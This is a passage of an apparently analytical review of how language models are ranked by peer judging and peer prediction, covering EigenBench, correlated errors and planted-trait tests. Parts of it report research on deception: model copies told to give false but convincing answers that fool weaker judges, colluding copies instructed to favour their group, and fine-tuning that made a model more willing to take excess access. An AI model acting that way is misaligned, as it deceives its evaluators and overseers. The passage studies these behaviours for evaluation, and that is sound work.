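Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and two participants, a source and a target, are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both answer honestly, they agree on 68% of questions. Given the source's answer, a predictor that assumes honesty therefore changes the probability of the target's answer from 0.50 to 0.68 when the two agree and to 0.32 when they disagree. The source scores 0.31 when they agree and −0.45 when they disagree. Over many questions, an honest source averages 0.07, one that answers at random averages −0.07, and one that always says the opposite of what it believes averages −0.21.

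The first theorem generalises this example. It assumes that all participants and predictors share a prior, meaning they agree on how probable each combination of answers is before seeing any. Honest answers and predictions then form an equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

The proof relies on the fact that an honest source's expected score in this equilibrium equals the mutual information between its answers and the target's, a standard measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other. Distorting an answer can't add information about what someone else will say, but it doesn't always remove any. If both participants in the example reversed every answer, they would still agree 68% of the time and still average 0.07. Batchelder and Romney found the same ambiguity in agreement on yes/no questions.

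Shared prior beliefs are a strong assumption for models trained on different data, and Qiu and colleagues call it the biggest barrier to practical use. Their second theorem replaces it with a weaker one. Beliefs may differ as long as everyone's come from the same population and the differences are bounded. With enough participants and enough predictors, honesty is then very probably an approximate equilibrium, in which lying gains at most a small amount ε (epsilon). The number needed of each is

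(16K/ε) × log(K/ε + A/δ)

Here A is the number of possible answers and δ (delta) is the chance that the guarantee fails. K is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly two participants' answers can be linked and one on how far beliefs about a single answer can differ. For four-option questions with K = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,500 participants and 1,500 predictors. Many of the experiments used only four participants and one predictor, so the theorem can explain why larger groups help but doesn't guarantee the results.

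Neither theorem requires a correct answer to exist. A participant's honest answer could be its opinion on which of two responses is kinder, so peer prediction fits questions about values better than the jury theorems do. But its guarantee is weaker, because it only gives a model a reason to report what it believes. If most of the group believes that flattery is kind, honest reports of that belief will score well. The incentive also works only on models that train on the score or deliberately try to raise it, so experiments are needed to find out whether the method can rank ordinary models.

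### Small predictors and large deceivers

The participants in the main ranking test were three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, a rough measure of model size. The predictor was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and philosophy, and used the answer keys only for checking. The larger models tended to score higher, as expected, but this order is easy to recover with only three models so far apart in size.

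A comparison with accuracy is more informative. For each model in each domain, the team compared the average peer-prediction score with the share of correct answers. The overall correlation was 0.50, but it varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All non-science domains | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
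| General knowledge | −0.56 |

A test on GPQA, which covers only science, would therefore have shown this method at its best. In the humanities, the scores had essentially no relation to accuracy, even though those questions also had answer keys. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in the sciences. If that is right, the method might do even worse at ranking models on kindness.

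In another set of experiments, on deception, the team told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. They compared peer prediction with an ordinary model judge that rates each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive copies were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, its ratings separated honest from deceptive answers less well than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the copies were more than 100 times the size of the predictor.

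The proposed explanation is that a strong predictor can often work out the target's answer without the source. A weak one relies on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a false one hurts it more. A predictor with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy above the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the participants had 3 billion parameters, but on only 54% when they were copies of itself. Size doesn't explain all the results, however. A 7-billion-parameter predictor reached 81% with participants of 1.5 billion, and a 3-billion-parameter predictor reached only 44% with participants of 7 billion.

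A bad choice of predictor can therefore reverse the result. In a test with participants of up to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The team recommends trying several predictors on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. That is sensible for science questions, but it requires some answer keys, and none exist for kindness.

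The scores also depend on how many participants are deceptive. With four participants and the Mistral predictor, honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when at least two were. With the 360-million-parameter predictor, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores for training. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Further training towards high-scoring answers, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

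### Which results are comparable

The tests differ in what they take as the right order and in how many models they rank:

| Study | Reference | Models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Answer key or reference text* | | | |
| Dhurandhar and colleagues, summaries | Reference summaries | 5 to 15 at a time | Rank-biased overlap about 0.88 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Accuracy by domain | 3 | Correlation 0.50 |
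| *Human preference* | | | |
| Ning and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 15 | tau 0.77 |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 20 | Spearman 0.9955 |
| Gao and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 6, closely matched | tau 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Dhurandhar and colleagues, moral dialogue | Three annotators | 4 | tau 0.67 |

PiCO's Chatbot Arena test is the closest match to the GPQA experiment. Both ranked 15 models of widely varying ability, and both reversed 12 of 105 pairs. In PiCO's group, LLaMA-13B scores 2.6 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and GPT-3.5 scores 7.9. The identical count is a coincidence, but it suggests that a peer-judged ranking of a mixed group can match human votes about as well as it matches an answer key, so the questions evidently don't need a single correct answer.

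This only partly supports using peer judgment for values, because general ability probably decides many of the votes across such a wide range of models. Of these tests, only the one on moral dialogue came close to ranking models by their values, and it included just four models.

PiCO can also be compared with the judge-aware method, which ranked all 15 of PiCO's models and five more. With equal weights, PiCO's judges reached a tau of 0.54, while the other panel's Spearman correlation of 0.97 implies a tau of at least 0.83. Part of this gap comes from the five extra models, among them GPT-4 and two Claude models, which are easy to place near the top. The rest probably comes from the judges. PiCO used the 2023 candidates themselves as judges, whereas Xu and colleagues used separate panels that included much newer models. Choosing better judges may well have improved the ranking more than any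 method of weighting them.

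## How often models agree on wrong answers

Most guarantees for ranking by agreement assume that judges make mistakes independently. But on tests with an answer key, models give the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. These shared errors limit how accurate a group of models can be when they vote on answers. They do less harm to a ranking of the models, except near the top, where a strong model can lose marks for being right when most of the others are wrong.

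### The same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the paper considers only the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

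Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, apparently because one is built on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9% of theirs, though they have no publicly known connection.

More accurate models also make more similar errors. According to the team's regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss. Sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points on Helm, but 7 on the Hugging Face questions. Favoring strong judges over weak ones, as PiCO does by removing the lowest scorers, may therefore make the remaining judges' errors more similar.

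*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even more overlap. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions written by lawyers and law students. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A few of the hardest questions were unfair because they concerned a document the models had not seen or a ruling from after their training. But most errors were on questions that some models answered correctly.

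In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5's answers resembled those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Manrique and colleagues conclude that shared answers reflect ability more than a shared developer. Some of this similarity follows from accuracy alone, because their measure includes correct answers. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the questions and Opus on 86.9%, so both must have been right on at least 77%.

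### Confident errors on GPQA

Some systems check whether one model agrees with itself by asking it the same question many times, and they treat a repeated answer as a confident one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 answers that 53 students in a graduate course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, and the students collected 50 answers to each. Ding compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with whether that answer was right.

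The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the test, and never exceeded 0.38 on GPQA. In 77% of GPQA cases, the largest model, the full GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement barely indicated accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step, with 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong.

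Some of this consistency may come from a preference for certain option letters rather than for the answers themselves. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the margins of error overlap. EigenBench's tie rule guards against this kind of bias, but it can't detect a judge that consistently prefers the wrong answer.

A much smaller check in the same study concerns errors shared between developers. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

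| Claude model | Questions that both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The result for Opus could be luck, and all three rows are based on very few questions. All four models missed six of the 46, including one on which they all chose D although the answer key lists B. Ding notes that some GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few of these shared errors may be mistakes in the key.

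### Better marks for similar mistakes

To find out whether stronger models really make more similar mistakes, one has to remove the agreement that comes from both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with the measure

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

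Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Question difficulty explains little of this increase, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

Nine models marked free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. With so many questions, chance can't explain this reversal.

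The bias extended beyond models related to the judge. Every judge tended to give better marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to its own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. More accurate models also got better marks, and for the larger judges accuracy mattered more than similarity. These results are correlational, and the team points out that proving the cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

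Kim and colleagues show how such a bias arises without favouritism. They used one model as the judge and marked all the others against its answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted their shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

### When a vote finds the right answer

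In the Colombian study, the most popular answer among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. That is about ten points better than the average model but worse than the best four, and well below Gemini's 90.5%. If the models had made their errors independently, a majority of 15 with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not identify which one. Manrique and colleagues conclude that more reliable answers will have to come from better models or from looking up the law, not from consensus.

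*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The model Qwen3 235B wrote 12 solutions to each question, and the paper compared several methods of picking a correct one. In the consensus method, models from different developers each solved the question once, without seeing the solutions or each other's work, and their most common answer determined which solution was picked. The other methods included four trained verifiers, which are models trained on examples to score solutions.

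| How the answer was chosen | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of Qwen's 12 answers | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Best of the four trained verifiers | 95.6% | 32.3% |
| Consensus of different models | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| A correct solution was available | 98.6% | 53.0% |

Consensus beat every verifier on both tests, though its lead over the best one could be due to chance each time. The GPQA scores are surprisingly low, probably because the models had little room to reason. A version of Qwen3 235B has a published score of 77.5%.

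Liu attributes the success of consensus to errors that are less closely related. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models from different developers. Some relation remains, and Liu derives a limit from it:

P(all M models give the same wrong answer) = s^M × P(all M models are wrong)

Here s is the chance that a model, when wrong, picks the wrong answer that the other models also tend to pick. If four models all fail on the same 30% of questions and s is 0.5, they will unanimously give the same wrong answer on about 2% of all questions. No method based on agreement can detect those errors. Liu measured a rate of 3% for such unanimous errors on GPQA and zero on AIME. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA (20 of 26 questions).

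The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu concedes that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. In the Colombian group, every model had one vote, although accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%.

Giving some models more weight than others could help, but the most direct way to set the weights requires known answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of events such as a government shutdown. Weights learned from 160 questions with known outcomes gave better forecasts on 94 later questions than any single model or simple average.

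### Why an order is easier to recover than the answers

A group can put two models in the right order without getting every question right, because it only has to favour the better model on balance. A judge that sides with the better model on 60% of the questions where the two differ is unreliable on any single question. But if its mistakes on different questions are independent, Condorcet's jury theorem applies with questions in place of jurors, and the judge will put the two models in the right order about 90% of the time after 50 such questions and almost always after 448.

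Many shared errors also do not affect the comparison between two candidates. If most judges favour the wrong answer to a question but both candidates gave the same answer, the judges' error gives neither an advantage.

If wrong answers coincide 50% to 71% of the time, as in Ding's check, the formula in the theory section implies that a judge needs only 33% to 42% accuracy to favour better candidates. Only two or three of the 15 models in the GPQA experiment scored below about 42%. This may be why the peer ranking got the broad order right despite shared errors, although the formula assumes that models don't tend to miss the same questions.

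Tests with several judges show the same contrast between single verdicts and rankings. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, had three models check the responses of 14 models, including two of the judges, against thousands of criteria, such as whether a response stayed in character. The judges agreed on 94% to 96% of the criteria, but responses met about 90% of the criteria under any judge, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.53 to 0.64. Yet the judges' rankings of the 14 models had correlations of at least 0.97, probably because the disagreements averaged out over so many criteria. The scores were less stable, and changing the judge moved a model's score by 7 points on average.

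Rankings are less reliable with fewer verdicts and fewer models. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice needs that a user only implies. Three judges scored seven models on 50 conversations. Their kappa ranged from 0.35 to 0.46, and the correlations between their rankings from 0.64 to 0.89.

One part of that benchmark tests whether a model can still offer something useful after the user has said the task is finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first under every judge, but its lead was 25.5 points with OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 points with a Claude judge and 5.0 with Kimi. A leaderboard that used only GPT-5.4 as judge would have ranked the right model first but shown a very misleading lead.

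Both benchmarks compare judges only with each other, so similar rankings don't rule out a bias that all three judges share.

### The penalty for being right alone

Shared errors do the most damage to a model that knows something the others don't. Suppose we use the majority's answers to 100 questions as the key. The majority is right on 84 of them, roughly as in the Colombian study, and wrong on 16. Three models take the test:

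| | Right where the majority is right (84 questions) | Right where the majority is wrong (16 questions) | Same error as the majority | True score | Score against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 | 13 | 2 | 89 | 78 |
| Model B | 71 | 1 | 14 | 72 | 85 |
| Model C | 50 | 1 | 12 | 51 | 62 |

Model C comes last whether the models are scored against the answer key or the majority answer, because it misses so many of the questions on which the majority is right. But under majority scoring, model A falls from first to second, and its true lead of 17 points over B becomes a deficit of 7. Each time A is right and B makes the majority's mistake, A loses a point and B gains one, so the gap shifts by two points.

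This situation is plausible. In the Colombian study, the majority was wrong on about 48 questions, and at least one model answered 43 of these correctly. Gemini answered 276 questions correctly and the majority 257, so Gemini must have been right on at least 19 questions that the majority got wrong. Scoring against the majority would have marked those correct answers wrong.

The penalty works the same way in pairwise judging, because judges that share the wrong answer will prefer the candidate that gave it. This may be one reason Kimi K2 placed low in the GPQA peer ranking. A lower trust score also reduces a model's weight as a judge, though on GPQA the weights differed too little for that to matter much.

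The penalty for disagreeing with the majority falls mainly on the best models because they have the most correct answers that others lack. A weak model that disagrees is usually wrong and deserves the lower score. On a science test, the answer key can be used afterwards to tell these cases apart. Kindness has no answer key, so a model with an unusual but perceptive idea of it will get the same verdicts from its peers as a model that has misunderstood it.

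### Judged prose

Models that judge writing can make the same error even though they give scores instead of choosing from lettered answers. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investment pitch for a company selling school tutoring in China. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 and praised its professional presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the researchers told the judges to recall relevant facts before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini still gave 9.9.

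The main experiment used these three judges, 100 writing tasks and 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.99. The models were not hard to rank, because their average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. On individual texts by the same model, the correlation between two judges was 0.72.

The judges also tended to agree less about better models. They agreed least about the best writer, DeepSeek-R1, on a measure that counts differences in how generously they score. Their agreement on it was 0.38, compared with an average of 0.67 for all models. On ordinary correlation, which ignores generosity, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest agreement and the worst model had the lowest, so the pattern is real but has exceptions.

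Song and colleagues think that judges can spot bad writing from surface features but have little to judge by when everything is polished. A simpler reason may be that when all of a model's texts are good, their scores lie close together, so small differences between judges lower the correlation more. Either way, peer verdicts are least dependable for choosing between the best models, which is where a developer would most like to use them.

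The judges also agreed much more when they shared a list of criteria. When each judge wrote its own criteria for texts by DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between judges was 0.22. It rose to 0.54 when they all used the same five headings, such as style and structure, though each still decided what the headings meant. EigenBench gives every judge the same constitution, so some of its judges' agreement about kindness might disappear if each had to decide for itself what kindness involves.

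## Tests on models given a known trait

There is no answer key for kindness, but researchers can make one model kinder than another and check whether it ranks higher. They can fine-tune the model on kind answers or instruct it to be kind. Psychologists call this a known-groups test. For example, a new anxiety questionnaire should give higher scores to patients in treatment for anxiety than to the general public. With language models, the testers create the difference themselves, so they know which of two models should score higher on the trait, though not by how much.

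### A model trained to be loving

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, fine-tuned three small models to play eleven characters, including a sarcastic assistant, a malicious one and a "loving" one. Each character is based on a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the small model answers the same prompts as it normally would. Training then pushes the small model towards the larger model's answers and away from its own. Finally, the small model writes 12,000 texts in its new character, including autobiographies and conversations with a copy of itself, and is trained on those too.

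Chang and colleagues used EigenBench to compare the loving version of Llama 3.1 8B with the original Llama, another copy with the loving constitution in its instructions, and three other small models. All six judged one another against the same constitution, reworded as criteria for comparing responses. The last column gives each model's share of the trust, which determines its weight as a judge, calculated from its Elo score by reversing the Elo formula.

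| Model | Elo | Share of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to be loving | 1579 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to be loving | 1573 | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1468 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1447 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 1434 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 1426 | 11% |

The original Llama came last and its two loving versions came first, about 150 points ahead. The method clearly passed this test, but the test was easy. The eight models on the kindness leaderboard span only 116 points, so the planted difference was probably larger than any difference between those models.

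The two loving models are also judges, and together they have more than half the weight. The instructed one is given the constitution both when it answers and when it judges. If a loving model favors answers just because they match its own style, the weighting magnifies that bias. Recalculating the scores from only the other four judges' verdicts would show how much this matters.

The judges may also have recognized the two loving versions by their phrasing, without considering whether an answer would help the user. Both versions learned their manner from the constitution, which prescribes gratitude, quiet optimism and appreciation for the "interconnectedness of life".

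The instructed and the fine-tuned model are only six points apart, although Maiya and colleagues found a large difference between the two approaches. When they told models to drop any role-play, the instructed ones often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the fine-tuned ones usually stayed in character. EigenBench's scenarios aren't designed to break the character, so they can't show how firmly the models hold it. Maiya and colleagues warn that their own tests may be circular because they rely on model judges. In several of them, the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the training answers. GLM was not among the six judges in the EigenBench test, so that test is a useful check on their results.

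Fine-tuning can also shift traits that it doesn't target. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that some of these side effects are similar whatever the target is. It predicted each training run's side effects from the average of the other runs, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual results. A fairer comparison for the loving Llama would therefore be a Llama fine-tuned on something unrelated.

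### Eleven traits at once

A 2026 paper, *Side Effects of Character Training*, makes that comparison on a larger scale. It takes eleven versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained on one of eleven constitutions, and uses EigenBench to score every version against every constitution. It also includes the original Qwen and three large models so that the group has some competent judges.

Training a model on a constitution raised its score on that constitution by an average of 156 points. The gain was largest for sycophancy (241 points) and smallest for goodness (15). All ten versions trained on something else scored below the original Qwen on goodness. This is probably because Qwen's developer had already trained it to be helpful and harmless, so its goodness score was already high.

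The known-groups test failed on the misalignment constitution, whose criteria describe an assistant that takes quiet pleasure in causing harm. The version trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points, more than the 115 gained by the version trained to be misaligned. The paper treats this as a harmful side effect of training a model to be sarcastic. That may be right, but the judges may instead have mistaken mockery for malice, and either explanation would fit the scores.

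Instructing Qwen gave less consistent results than training it. The version with the mathematical constitution in its instructions scored 26 points below the original on that constitution, whereas the trained version gained 223. The version instructed to be misaligned scored above the original on *goodness*, but this is hardly a fault in the ranking, because the model refused to act misaligned. In one scenario, another AI asked it to vouch for doctored training records, and it recommended transparency instead.

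Some judges also had trouble with a constitution that rewards harm. One wrote that a response "aligns well with the criteria for an ethical and responsible AI", although the criteria in its prompt were malicious. Such a judge may vote for the wrong response while giving sensible reasons.

### Planted quirks and unmodified models

Anthropic's Bloom measures models' behaviour without peer ranking. An evaluator model, usually Claude Opus 4.1, invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the conversations from 1 to 10. To test Bloom, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as becoming steadily more peppy or defending the moral worth of inanimate objects. They hid these instructions from the evaluator and ran 50 conversations with each quirky model and its unmodified counterpart.

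Bloom separated the modified model from the unmodified one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as often in the transcripts. The peppy model scored about six points above its unmodified counterpart when other evaluators conducted the conversations, but only about one point above it when GPT-5 did.

Gupta and colleagues also ranked four unmodified Claude models by how often they favoured themselves when they were supposed to judge neutrally. The team repeated the ranking with different settings and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time):

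| What the team varied | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of example conversations | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Length of the conversations | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The last column is calculated from W. An agreement of 0.38 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three models changed with the evaluator's reasoning effort. Bloom detected every planted quirk that made a real difference, but it could not reliably rank four ordinary models. EigenBench's known-groups results do not rule out the same weakness.

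### How large a change a test can detect

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses planted changes of several sizes. He begins with a null test, in which the same model answers all the questions twice, so the difference between its two scores should be zero. Across 40 model set-ups, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two cases, about as many as would be expected by chance.

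Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The comparison was a copy trained only on correct answers to the same questions, which removes the general effects of fine-tuning. One set of test questions asked whether the model would take more access or resources than its task needed. The table gives the change in the share of answers that declined, in percentage points:

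| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked no worse than the comparison copy, even though the test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, it was 30 points worse. Readings of its internal state also showed that training had changed it. A test can therefore detect or miss a planted trait depending on a setting that testers may not think to report.

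Chang and colleagues do not report a null test, which would only require entering the same model twice under different names and seeing how far apart the scores fall. They also do not report tests on models trained on different amounts of data for the same trait. So far we know that EigenBench can detect a very large difference. Testing versions of Llama trained on a quarter, half and three quarters of the loving data would show how small a difference it can detect.

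### Persona or model

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues tested five models, each with no instructions and with instructions for four personas: utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. All 25 combinations judged one another on kindness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the empathetic persona came first. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in trust scores and the model for 21%. They conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

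The calculation splits the variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' averages

Chang and colleagues attribute the first part to the persona and the second to the model. But the first part also includes differences in how a persona affects each model. Suppose model A has a trust score of 0.3 with an empathetic persona and 0.2 with a corporate one, and model B has the reverse. Both personas average 0.25, so neither produces higher scores overall, yet the formula attributes all of the variance to the persona. The 79% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the personas alone.

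The 21% is also not far above what chance would produce. If we shuffled the 25 scores at random among the combinations, the model's share would still average 4/24, or about 17%. The result would be much more convincing if the personas' own averages explained most of the remaining 79%, because little random variation would then be left to produce differences between models. Chang and colleagues don't report how much the personas' averages explain.

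The split also depends on what the experimenters vary. *Side Effects of Character Training* combines three kinds of training with three kinds of instructions, all on one base model. Leaving out any interaction between them, the training explained 78.5% of the variance and the instructions 21.5%. The training explained 95% on the loving constitution but only 43% on the misalignment constitution. Both experiments show that instructions can change a score a lot. A user who wants a kinder assistant might gain more by rewriting the instructions than by switching to a model a few places higher on the leaderboard.

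### Self-ratings can pass the same test

The kindness ratings that eight models gave themselves disagreed with the peer ranking about Claude and Grok. The other pairs, and the other two constitutions, give a more mixed picture. These counts are calculated from the published scores:

| Constitution | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Tied in one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 16 | 8 | 4 |
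| Conservatism | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Deep ecology | 12 | 14 | 2 |

For kindness, the two rankings put twice as many pairs of models in the same order as in the opposite order. For the other constitutions, they put more pairs in the opposite order than in the same order. The self-ratings seem to partly reflect how readily a model agrees with any statement about itself. GPT 4.1 gave itself 6.5 out of 7 for kindness, 6.6 for conservatism and 6.67 for deep ecology, although the last two conflict. Claude 4 Sonnet's self-rating was the lowest, or tied for the lowest, on all three.

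Self-ratings can do very well on a known-groups test. *MindShift* (2025) gave models the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire for people, after prompts designed to raise or lower particular scores. In large instruction-tuned models, the scores moved in the expected direction 95% to 100% of the time. The paper concludes that the questionnaire is a valid tool for assessing language models' personality.

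Studies that compare such answers with behaviour are much less encouraging. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, models acted less on the statements they endorsed more strongly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between what models say about themselves and what they do. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), earlier work has shown that the answers are stable enough to score and differ between models, but not that the scores mean what they would for a person.

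A model told to be anxious will describe itself as anxious on a questionnaire, so the questionnaire passes the test. EigenBench judges responses to ordinary questions instead, so a model can't raise its score just by describing itself as kind. But a model told to be loving will also write conspicuously loving responses, and detecting those is much easier than deciding which of two unprompted models is kinder.

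### How stable the scores are

Chang and colleagues also changed parts of the procedure that ought not to matter much. The largest effect came from the scenarios. Besides the r/AskReddit questions, they tried AIRiskDilemmas, a set of moral dilemmas written by a language model, and prompts that volunteers had written for the Open Assistant project. These are the kindness scores of five models:

| Model | r/AskReddit | Open Assistant | AIRiskDilemmas |
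|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | 1568 | 1543 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1460 | 1538 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1478 | 1403 | 1433 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | 1559 | 1493 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | 1448 | 1468 |

Gemini comes first every time, but Grok scores 91 points higher on Open Assistant than on r/AskReddit and moves from fourth place almost to the top. Kendall's tau between the two orders is only 0.4, with three of the ten pairs reversed, although Chang and colleagues describe the scores as relatively consistent. Some of the difference may be real, since a model can be kind in small talk and callous about hypothetical disasters. If so, it would be more accurate to call the r/AskReddit score "kindness on r/AskReddit questions".

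The wording of the constitution mattered less. Five models each wrote a conservatism constitution from Russell Kirk's ten principles, and the standard deviation of a model's score across the five versions was at most 16 points. No model seemed to benefit from having written the criteria. Still, 16 points is enough to reorder the top six models for conservatism. All five versions came from the same ten principles, so the test doesn't cover different ideas of what conservatism is.

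Adding models to the group also had small effects. Chang and colleagues started with four models and added Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or both. The largest change was Grok's drop of 23 points, which put it behind GPT 4.1 when both Claude models were added. Sonnet gained 13 points when Haiku was present, but Haiku lost 7 when Sonnet was, so there is no clear sign that the two favoured each other.

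Chang and colleagues tested deliberate favouritism by instructing copies of one model to prefer their own group's responses, then adding up to five of them to three ordinary personas. The group's scores rose quickly as it grew, while the ordinary personas' scores stayed roughly the same relative to one another. The copies did not always follow the instruction, and Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful one would let such a group dominate once it was in the majority.

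They measured the effect of data volume in a run with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons. They repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of verdicts and compared the scores each produced. The difference was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of verdicts, so four times as much data halves it. According to their fitted curve, two sets of 70,000 verdicts would give scores that differ by about 3% for a typical model, or about 5 Elo points. This figure doesn't include the much larger effect of choosing other scenarios, because the two sets largely share the same ones.

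None of these checks tests accuracy. *The Metanym Game* (2026), which presents another benchmark without an answer key, acknowledges the same limit in its own consistency measure, since a consistent judge can be "consistently *wrong*". Instability is more informative, because if a ranking changes with the scenarios, no single ranking can represent them all.

### A public leaderboard

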